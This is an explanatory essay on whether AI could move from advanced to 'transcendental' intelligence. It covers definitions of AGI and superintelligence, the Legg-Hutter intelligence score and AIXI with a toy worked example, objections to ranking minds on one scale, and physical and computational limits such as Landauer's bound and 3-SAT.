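# Whether machines can go from advanced to transcendental intelligence

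## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it. Some writers on its future divide such machines into two tiers. Machines with advanced intelligence match or exceed skilled humans on many tasks, using methods and concepts that people already have. Machines with transcendental intelligence, the supposed top tier, would make rapid conceptual leaps and reliably out-think capable opponents across many domains. The claim is that machines may reach advanced intelligence without ever reaching transcendental intelligence.

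To make a conceptual leap is to form a new concept or framework that makes it possible to solve problems that could not be stated or solved with the old ones. Negative numbers are an example. For someone who has only the counting numbers, "five take away seven" has no answer. Negative numbers give it one, and they also make it possible to answer many questions about debts and temperatures. European mathematicians argued for centuries over whether to accept them, and "rapid" here means much faster than that.

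Out-thinking is winning by better reasoning, with material, information and speed equal or accounted for. For example, two chess players have the same pieces and the same time, and one sees a trap four moves deep that the other walks into. The comparison would be spoiled if one player started with an extra queen or had seen the other's notes. Speed is harder to account for. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis judge that speed was the major reason IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because the machine could search billions of moves while a person considered perhaps hundreds. It is not obvious whether Deep Blue reasoned better or only did much more reasoning.

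### The label and its nearest relatives

"Transcendental" is a label, not an established technical term. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Its terms for the forms such systems might take include "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", but not "transcendental". The closest technical term is "transcendence", which *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, arguments and computer code. The paper starts from the observation that these models learn to mimic people yet show capabilities beyond those of any one person. That is a much lower standard than a top tier of intelligence, because a model that has absorbed the knowledge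 of a chemist and a lawyer already has more knowledge than either of them.

The idea is older than the label. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the same passage with the idea that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence in much the same way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Arbital, an online reference work, treats the two concepts as the same.

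Good and Bostrom specify how much better the machine must be, but neither requires it to think differently. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), published in a US Marine Corps journal, describes something closer to the two marks. It contrasts the "narrowly exceptional" AI of 2023 with a future system that would form strategies and theories of war beyond those of the most intelligent human, using concepts that human minds might be unable to follow. Zweibelson presents this system as speculative and decades or more away, but he thinks armies should start thinking about it.

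Researchers today mostly use the terms AGI and ASI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

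Genewein and colleagues suggest comparing an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand people working for ten years make 200,000 working years, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field. The cut-off date keeps the standard fixed, since better tools make people more capable. Without it, people could in the extreme case meet any challenge by building an ASI first and giving it the problem.

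ASI is the closest standard term to transcendental intelligence, but it is only a rough match because it is defined solely by results. A research field usually produces new concepts over ten years, so a machine that beat it would need conceptual leaps too, or another route to the same results, such as a fast search through an enormous number of candidates. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes a bare baseline for superintelligence as a great many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. That baseline doesn't require a new kind of thought, so people could agree that a machine was an ASI and still disagree about whether it had the first mark.

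The second mark also needs a qualification, because out-thinking is visible only where the opponent's play leaves room for improvement. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could not beat a careful human because correct play on both sides ends in a draw.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues consider current models already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The recent feats they list include a proof that the equations for fluid flow under an outside force can break down in finite time, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They also list the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating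 system, with draft repairs. Much of this comes from the developers' own announcements, and some of it is provisional, such as the "candidate" refutations of a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. The same models have clear practical limitations in continual learning (learning after training), tasks that involve very long stretches of material, and robust planning. Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, though critics cited by the Institute for Law & AI doubt that the leading ones measure flexible, general ability. By any fair reading, current models have advanced intelligence, but it is much harder to say whether their mathematics contains a conceptual leap or only a very strong use of existing concepts.

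### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the case for doubting that machines will go further runs as follows.

1. Transcendental intelligence differs from advanced intelligence in kind, and not only in amount.
2. More of what produced advanced systems need not produce it.
3. A barrier may lie between the two tiers.
4. So machines may never reach the upper one.

Without a test for a difference "in kind", premise 1 is only a way of speaking. Denning and Lewis offered one in American Scientist. They ranked machines from level 0 to level 6, starting with simple automation and moving through programs that learn from examples to "creative" and "aspirational" AI. Their rule was that machines at a lower level cannot learn functions that machines at a higher level can, so making a computer faster does not raise its level. In 2019 they knew of no working machine at either of the top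 two levels. The rule is a good one, but they named no function that a creative machine could learn and a machine one level down could not.

Others doubt that there is any difference in kind. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum that ends in AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is a natural ceiling. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* reports that his reasons were about hardware: nerve cells fire 100 to 200 times a second while silicon runs at billions of cycles a second, and the brain uses 20 watts while a data centre draws hundreds of megawatts. Those are reasons to expect more and faster thinking, but they leave open whether it would be a different kind of thinking, which is the complaint in the post's title. *Artificial Intelligence as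 Strange Intelligence* raises a different objection, that general intelligence does not reduce to a single quantity in any non-arbitrary way. If so, a machine can be far above people at one thing and below them at another, and "tier" may be the wrong concept.

Premise 2 is about scale. Much of the recent progress in AI came from training larger models on more data with more computing power, and performance has often improved along smooth, predictable curves. Genewein and colleagues still list "Is scaling enough?" as an open question. They note that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from cleverer search. That supports the premise. But they also see no fundamental theoretical obstacle so far to extending present methods to ASI, though they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.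 Scaling is one of four routes they describe. The others are new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of cooperating AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. Even if Premise 2 is true, one of those could still lead to ASI.

For premise 3, much depends on who has the burden of proof. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) places it on the doubter, arguing that it is natural to presume that algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer can follow) with true general intelligence exist, unless there is some deeper reason to expect an insurmountable obstacle. The presumption is reasonable, but it concerns general intelligence, and a defender of the top tier can accept it and place the barrier above that level.

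Premise 3 yields the conclusion almost by itself, and premises 1 and 2 are there to make premise 3 believable. If premise 1 is false and the tiers differ only in amount, the conclusion could still be true, because machines might run out of data, money or computing power before reaching the highest tier.

### "May never" and "cannot"

The conclusion that machines may never reach the top tier is deliberately weak. Anyone less than certain that they will reach it already accepts this conclusion, and only the arrival of such a machine could refute it. The claim that machines cannot reach the top tier needs a stronger argument because it rules out every machine that anyone could ever build.

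Writers move from the weaker wording to the stronger. Early in their article, Denning and Lewis write that artificial general intelligence "may be beyond the reach of machines". By the end, they conclude that human intelligence "is not computable". A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some program, given enough time and memory, would produce the right output for every input. So if human intelligence is not computable, no program on any computer could reproduce it. Their empty upper levels cannot support that conclusion, because they show only what nobody had built by 2019. It would have to rest entirely on their other grounds, which are the structure of the brain and the part that social life plays in thought.

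*Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) uses the weaker wording. It ranks AI systems for legal reasoning by how much they can do unaided. The top level, a superhuman Level 6, is a placeholder for something that "might never occur", and the paper doesn't claim that it will or won't.

"Possible" needs the same care, because it has at least four senses, each narrower than the one before.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A list of every possible chess game is logically possible but not physically possible, because by the usual estimates it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Something is technically possible if engineers know how to build it, or could find out with foreseeable methods. Fusion power stations break no law of physics, since the stars run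 on fusion, but decades of work have not yet produced one that sells electricity. Something is possible in practice if someone with the money, materials and permission can bring it about. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound when Concorde retired in 2003, although the knowledge of how to do it remained.

"Machines cannot reach the top tier" is usually a claim about logical or physical possibility, while "machines may never reach it" can be true for practical reasons, like those that ended Concorde flights. The two claims need different evidence. A shortage of funds doesn't show that physics forbids such a machine, and even if a suitable program is proven to exist, people may never find it.

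### Three sorts of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of ability that a system cannot pass. The barrier in premise 3 could be any of three kinds, with quite different consequences.

One sort of limit applies to any reasoner, whether it runs on nerve cells or silicon, so it gives humans no advantage over machines. Genewein and colleagues give examples: no signal travels faster than light, some experiments can't be sped up, and some questions have no general method of solution. An ASI would therefore be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that such limits seldom settle whether a particular feat, such as a cure for ageing, is out of reach. The limits support the claim only if they stop machines somewhere between advanced and transcendental intelligence.

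A second sort of ceiling would stop machines but not people. Machines would face one if human thought did something that no program can do, as Denning and Lewis concluded. This would require a difference between brains and computers that more computing power could never make up. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* also describes a position that is easy to confuse with this one, that the general intelligence of machines levels out at approximately the human level, so no machine surpasses humans, "Einstein included". That ceiling would be specific to machines only if people could rise above it. If they could not, it would be a limit on any reasoner that happens to fall at the human level.

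The third sort comes from the methods and resources actually available. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AI systems, but that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power might determine how far it gets. Training data is another constraint, since the supply of high-quality text is estimated to run out later this decade. A practical ceiling can look just like a permanent one, but a new method or a cheaper chip may lift it.

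The argument works only if the ceiling is low enough. Ord allows that machine capability may have an upper limit, conceptual or practical, and that growth which looks explosive at first would flatten as it approached that limit. But he also considers the case where growth flattens only many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Machine intelligence would then have a ceiling, but it might be far above what the two marks require.

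## Whether intelligence has a scale and a top

Talk of tiers and ceilings assumes that minds can be ranked, perhaps with one at the top. Psychologists rank people by IQ, but an IQ only compares a person with other people, and the average is always 100. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that such a measure would not suit machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology would keep shifting the average. They instead built an absolute scale, which scores each agent independently of how others perform and has a top. If this is the right scale, advanced and transcendental intelligence are two ranges on it, which counts against premise 1, the claim that they differ in kind.

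### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. It also sends back a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, much as a trainer rewards a dog with treats. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. The score is then

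Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which the definition caps at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K because a short program can print them, while a long random string has a high K. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. Σ means summing weight times expected reward over all the environments a computer could simulate.

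The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

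A toy case makes the sum easier to follow. Suppose there are only three environments, each lasting ten rounds, and in each round the agent presses a left or a right button. In Left World every press of the left button earns 0.1, and in Right World every press of the right button does. In Coin World a fair coin decides which button pays, so any agent averages 0.5 over the ten rounds. Let the weights be 0.5 for Left World, 0.25 for Coin World and 0.125 for Right World, as if their shortest programs were one, two and three bits long. (Real ones would be far longer.)

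A slow learner presses left nine times out of ten in Left World but presses right only two times out of ten in Right World.

| Environment | Weight | Slow learner's reward | Weight × reward | Best possible reward | Weight × best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Right World | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.125 |
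| Score | | | 0.6 | | 0.75 |

The slow learner scores 0.6. An agent that knew from the start which world it was in could score at most 0.75, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help predict how it will land.

An agent without that knowledge has to find out by pressing buttons. Its best first move is left, because Left World has the largest weight. If that earns nothing, it cannot be in Left World, and it should press right from then on. This agent earns 1 in Left World, 0.5 in Coin World and 0.9 in Right World, where it wasted one press. Its score is 0.7375, and no agent in the same position can do better. It loses 0.0125 by having to find out. The loss would be larger if mistakes were permanent. If the first press decided all the reward, the best score would be 0.625.

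Agents score higher if they do well in many different environments. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue very low because it can only play chess. It scores below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. The score also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. So two machines that always make the same choices get the same score, even if one uses a thousand times as much computing power.

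### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

At the top of the scale is AIXI, the ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues place at the end of the continuum of intelligence. Hutter designed AIXI before the score existed, and the score derives from a ranking of agents that he built around AIXI's equations. AIXI comes out on top because the scale was built that way, so the scale itself needs defending.

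AIXI begins with the universal prior. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, using the same weights as the score. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of hypotheses that made the observation unlikely. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process.

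The agent that scored 0.7375 is a miniature AIXI. Suppose it first presses left and earns no reward. That rules out Left World. Coin World would have produced that result half the time, so its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Right World would always have produced it, so its weight stays at 0.125. The two worlds are now equally likely, and on average another left press would earn 0.025 and a right press 0.075, so the agent switches to the right. It needs no separate curiosity rule to do this. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward.

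AIXI gets the highest score because its planning maximises the quantity that the score measures, expected reward averaged with those weights. Other agents can still beat it in a particular environment. One that always presses right earns 1 in Right World, against 0.9 for the miniature AIXI, but loses far more in Left World. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues allow that a conventionally trained large model might do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI can't outscore an agent that knows which environment it is in. Its reward in each environment is at most the best possible reward there, so its weighted total is at most the best possible total, which is 0.75 in the toy case.

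Even the most intelligent choice can end badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes again, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

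No computer, however powerful, can run AIXI, because K is incomputable. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Even if K were known, the planning would be far too slow to be practical.

AIXI can only be "approximated from below". Suppose a search finds a 100-bit program that describes some environment. Then K is at most 100. More searching may find a 90-bit program, which raises the estimated weight. The estimate can only rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell when it has got there, because a shorter program might still turn up. Agents can approach AIXI in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to improve with more computing power and running time, although the crude versions need rapidly growing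 amounts of computation for each equal gain. Large language models may be a rough example, since training them to predict huge amounts of text approximates the prediction half of AIXI. How well today's systems supply the planning half is an open question. Nothing in this theory marks a level at which a new kind of intelligence begins.

The theory is weakest as an account of how one agent out-thinks another. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable, so it cannot consider that it might be facing another AIXI. This makes it an odd model of a perfect strategist, which should be able to represent an opponent as clever as itself. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for other agents of this kind.

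### A world made of chess

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains what a top would mean by imagining a world of only chess games. The best strategy in that world is to follow every line of play to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. Nothing can play better than that, so intelligence in the chess world has a maximum. The calculation is far too long to carry out, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. In a world of tic-tac-toe, they would reach it quickly, and further thought would not help.

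Suppose that perfect chess counts as 1 and that programs improve steadily towards it over time. On a graph, this is a straight line that stops at 1. But someone could measure the same programs, playing the same games, by 1/(1−I), where I is the original number. Then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the curve rises to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at 0.5, and the same should be true of an equally small step near the top.

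Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, even a minute difference in score might decide which of them survives or holds power, as a fraction of a second decides a race. He admits that the analogy is weak. Still, it shows why a bounded scale wouldn't settle whether a machine could meet the second mark of transcendental intelligence, since an agent near the top might have little room to improve and yet beat its rivals every time.

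He leaves open where humans fall on the scale. If they are far below the top, machines could become so much more intelligent that people would in effect witness an explosion, even though the scale has an end. If they are close to the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Once a mind reaches the top, it can gain an advantage only through speed and information. If humans weren't far below that level, they could record what the machines did, replay it in slow motion and follow it. There would then be no higher tier of intelligence above humans, and people and machines would have the same upper limit.

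Hutter doubts that humans are near the top, though he "cannot rule it out". People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, not merely faster, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end with us. But this is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might score no better than some learning programs in complex environments of an unfamiliar kind. Finding out would take experiments.

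### Objections to a single scale

Everything so far depends on combining all of an agent's abilities into one number. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects that step in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, each with its own range, and that the usual ladder from animals through humans to machines repeats an old mistake about evolution. The lineages of all living species have survived equally long, so a more accurate chart places the species around the rim of a circle. He challenges anyone to rank the intelligence of animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

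He makes two further claims about ceilings. The first is that every dimension of intelligence must be finite, as physical quantities like speed are, and that we have no evidence that humans aren't already at the limit. But a finite limit can be a long way off. Light travels about 30 million times as fast as a good sprinter. His second claim is that design always involves trade-offs, so an all-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones, and no single machine will be better than people at everything. An all-purpose mind may well lose to specialised ones, but it doesn't follow that it can't be better than people at everything. It could lose to a specialised machine in every field and still beat people in all of them.

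The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but argue that turning it into a single number would require listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each should count, measuring performance on all of them and combining the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different score.

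Legg and Hutter base the weight of each task on the theory of computation rather than on anyone's opinion about which tasks are important. The weight depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes the task, and K depends on the reference machine that runs the program. Changing the reference machine changes every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expect the effect on highly intelligent machines to be small, but they concede that the order of two agents can change and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

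In the toy case, Left World is not inherently simpler than Right World, so another reference machine could reverse their weights, with 0.5 for Right World and 0.125 for Left World. The slow learner's score would then drop from 0.6 to 0.3375. A rival with the opposite strengths, earning 0.2 in Left World and 0.9 in Right World, would rise from 0.3375 to 0.6 and become the more intelligent of the two by this measure.

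AIXI's position depends on the same choice. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, quotes an earlier paper's finding that AIXI is the most intelligent agent if it uses the same reference machine as the score. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, because a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. It can matter more for an agent that acts, because the assumption may stop the agent from ever trying the action that would have proved it wrong. Bennett thinks the underlying mistake is to treat software as a mind separate from its hardware. He proposes a different upper bound, reached by an agent that always adopts the least specific rule consistent with what it has seen. He calls this bound objective, but it holds only for a given body or computer, and it assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is also a choice of weights.

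Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which is uneven across and within domains. A machine might combine brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. A single number works fairly well for humans because, as Legg and Hutter say, the standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing. In machines, strength in one ability may not come with strength in others. Language models already beat the average person on IQ-style tests, but hardly anyone takes that as proof of human-level general intelligence. So neither one silly mistake nor one triumph is enough to show whether a machine has outstanding general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They expect uneven progress, and they use the Legg-Hutter score as a guide to thinking, not as a literal measurement.

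Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think intelligence can have tiers even without a single scale. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that it can run into limits and bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They see no reason why a similar gap could not open between machines and us. This is a good reply to Kelly, whose squirrels remember acorns better than people do without coming close to overtaking them. However, the argument shows only that large gaps can exist. Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap "qualitative" but give no test that would distinguish a qualitative gap from a very large quantitative one.

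### The same progress on two measures

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. Ord argues that researchers often overlook this. Different ways of assigning numbers to the same ranking give different distances.

His example is chess. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where progress has been roughly linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year. Odds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to one grow exponentially, while their logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly. So the progress of chess programs is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and it is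 unclear which description is better.

Even a rise to infinity can come from the choice of measure. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred to one in a thousand, its reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, while the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. When it stops making mistakes, its reliability is 100% and the other figure is infinite. These are the same numbers that came out of Hutter's rescaled chess. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Early descriptions of black holes had an infinity at the outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates would remove the infinity at the centre.

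This affects how people read the best-known graphs of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Ord says this measure behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. If it went to infinity, the model could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do much harder tasks with less computing power.

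Rescaling a measure of intelligence doesn't change the order of the systems, as long as it preserves "better than". Ord also shows that if capability really does grow without bound in a finite time, it will do so on a logarithmic scale as well. But rescaling can change how big a jump looks. A sudden leap from advanced to transcendental intelligence on one graph could be an unremarkable step on another that is just as reasonable. Something important may also have changed even where the curve is smooth.

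### What premise 1 can still mean

Premise 1 can't safely be read as claiming a wide gap between two points on a scale. The Legg-Hutter score has no natural break between the tiers, other scores would space them differently, and nobody has shown that any one score is right.

But some comparisons don't need a scale. An agent that earns 1 in Left World, 0.5 in Coin World and 0.9 in Right World does at least as well as the slow learner in all three and better in two. It comes out ahead whatever the weights, as long as Left World and Right World count for something. The definition of ASI comes close to this idea, since it requires outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. So "above us" can have a clear meaning without a single measure of intelligence, although it doesn't mean "different in kind".

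Legg and Hutter describe an environment that shows what a difference in kind might be. The agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. A simple program that keeps a table of observations and actions can't learn this, however fast or long it runs, because it keeps no record of its own previous move. With one more step of memory, it can. Denning and Lewis's ranking of machines lacks this sort of example, a specific thing that one machine can learn and a lower one cannot. But nobody would call an extra step of memory transcendental, and it raises the Legg-Hutter score only a little, so by that measure the two machines differ in amount rather than in kind.

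Premise 1 therefore makes the most sense as a claim about particular abilities. It would be true if a transcendental machine could learn something important that advanced machines could not, however fast they ran and however long they practised. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't rule that out. The two marks would then need separate evidence, because if machine intelligence is strange, a machine could have one without the other. It might out-think every opponent without forming any new concepts, or produce a revolutionary theory and still lose badly in a negotiation.

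## Limits that physics, logic and chance set for any reasoner

AIXI gets the highest Legg-Hutter score by doing more calculation than any physical object could. A real reasoner, whether a brain or a data centre, has finite energy, time and information. Physics and mathematics set some limits that apply to both people and machines. The relevance of these limits to premise 3, the supposed barrier between the two tiers, depends on how far above human ability they lie.

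Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, bases his "limits of intelligence" argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* on the fact that any thinking machine has to obey the laws of physics. He grants that electronic machines probably have much higher limits than brains, but he sees no reason to suppose either that humans are near the limit or that it is far above us. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that the limits certainly exist but may be too far away to have any noticeable effect. They disagree about whether machine intelligence could grow explosively, though Walsh himself expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. Neither says how far away the limits are, but we can work that out for some of them.

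### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the computer must release heat as a result. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at this minimum would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

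Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy and judged that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. One of his methods, which adds up the signals between nerve cells and the work inside them, gives estimates from 10^13 to 10^17. Much of the uncertainty is about how much of a cell's chemistry matters to thought.

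Ordinary hardware erases many bits for each arithmetic operation. Suppose it erases 1,000. Then 10^15 operations a second require 10^18 erasures a second, and a machine at Landauer's limit could do 7,000 times as much computing as the brain on the same 20 watts. With Carlsmith's range, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 700,000.

Machines can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much as ten million brains, so its limit is ten million times higher. Present hardware is far from that limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, and each operation uses as much energy as about 240 million erasures at Landauer's limit. A computer that never discarded information could in principle use even less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasure.

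Two other limits from physics are even more remote. Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein derived a maximum for the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, that maximum is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A brain with 10^15 connections, each storing 100 bits, would hold only 10^17 bits. Heat, materials and cost would stop an engineer long before either limit did.

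Physics leaves a great deal of room for more computing. It is less certain that more computing would bring more intelligence, because the computation that some problems require grows faster than any computer's capacity can.

### Problems too large to search

In the problem known as 3-SAT, there is a row of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three switches and is met if at least one of them is in the right position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. The obvious method is to try every setting, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 10 switches have 1,024 and 300 have about 2 × 10^90.

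If a computer with the mass of the Earth had been running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, it could by now have tried every combination of 307 on-off switches, but not of 308, even if each check took only one bit operation. If computers doubled in speed every year, exhaustive search could cover one more switch each year. This is what Walsh means when he says that even exponential improvement is no match for computational complexity.

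3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is "fast" if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. No one has found such a method for 3-SAT or proved that none exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) notes that this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

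It is also uncertain how slow the best method has to be. For about 25 years, hundreds of results depended on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that, in the worst case, the work for 3-SAT multiplies by at least some fixed factor for each extra switch. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that would refute it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI checked its proof with Lean. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls the refutation a claim. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis,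 says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

Even if the algorithms are correct, they won't help solve real problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates the problem size at which Anthropic's method would start to beat the best older ones. With Majdoddin's improvements, and in an easy case with as many conditions as switches, that size is about 2^420 conditions. This number has 127 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Brunner and colleagues also consider a weaker conjecture from 1990 still plausible. It implies that no method can reduce the exponent in 2^n to any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99.

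If the review confirms the refutation, machines will have found something specialists missed for a quarter of a century. That would be surprising if people were already close to the limit of what any reasoner could discover about such problems.

Most of these results concern exact answers in the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of each size. In practice, people often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is also NP-hard. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best possible. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. As Eurasia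 Review points out, the route hadn't changed in the meantime, so a delivery company would have gained nothing by waiting for the proof.

Approximation has limits too. Setting the switches in 3-SAT by tossing coins meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share every time, even for lists whose conditions can all be met at once. Walsh is therefore right that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman machine that settles for approximate answers. But this result, too, limits only what a method can guarantee. 3-SAT programs routinely solve industrial problems with huge numbers of switches, because those problems have patterns that the programs can exploit. A more intelligent machine might find patterns that people have missed.

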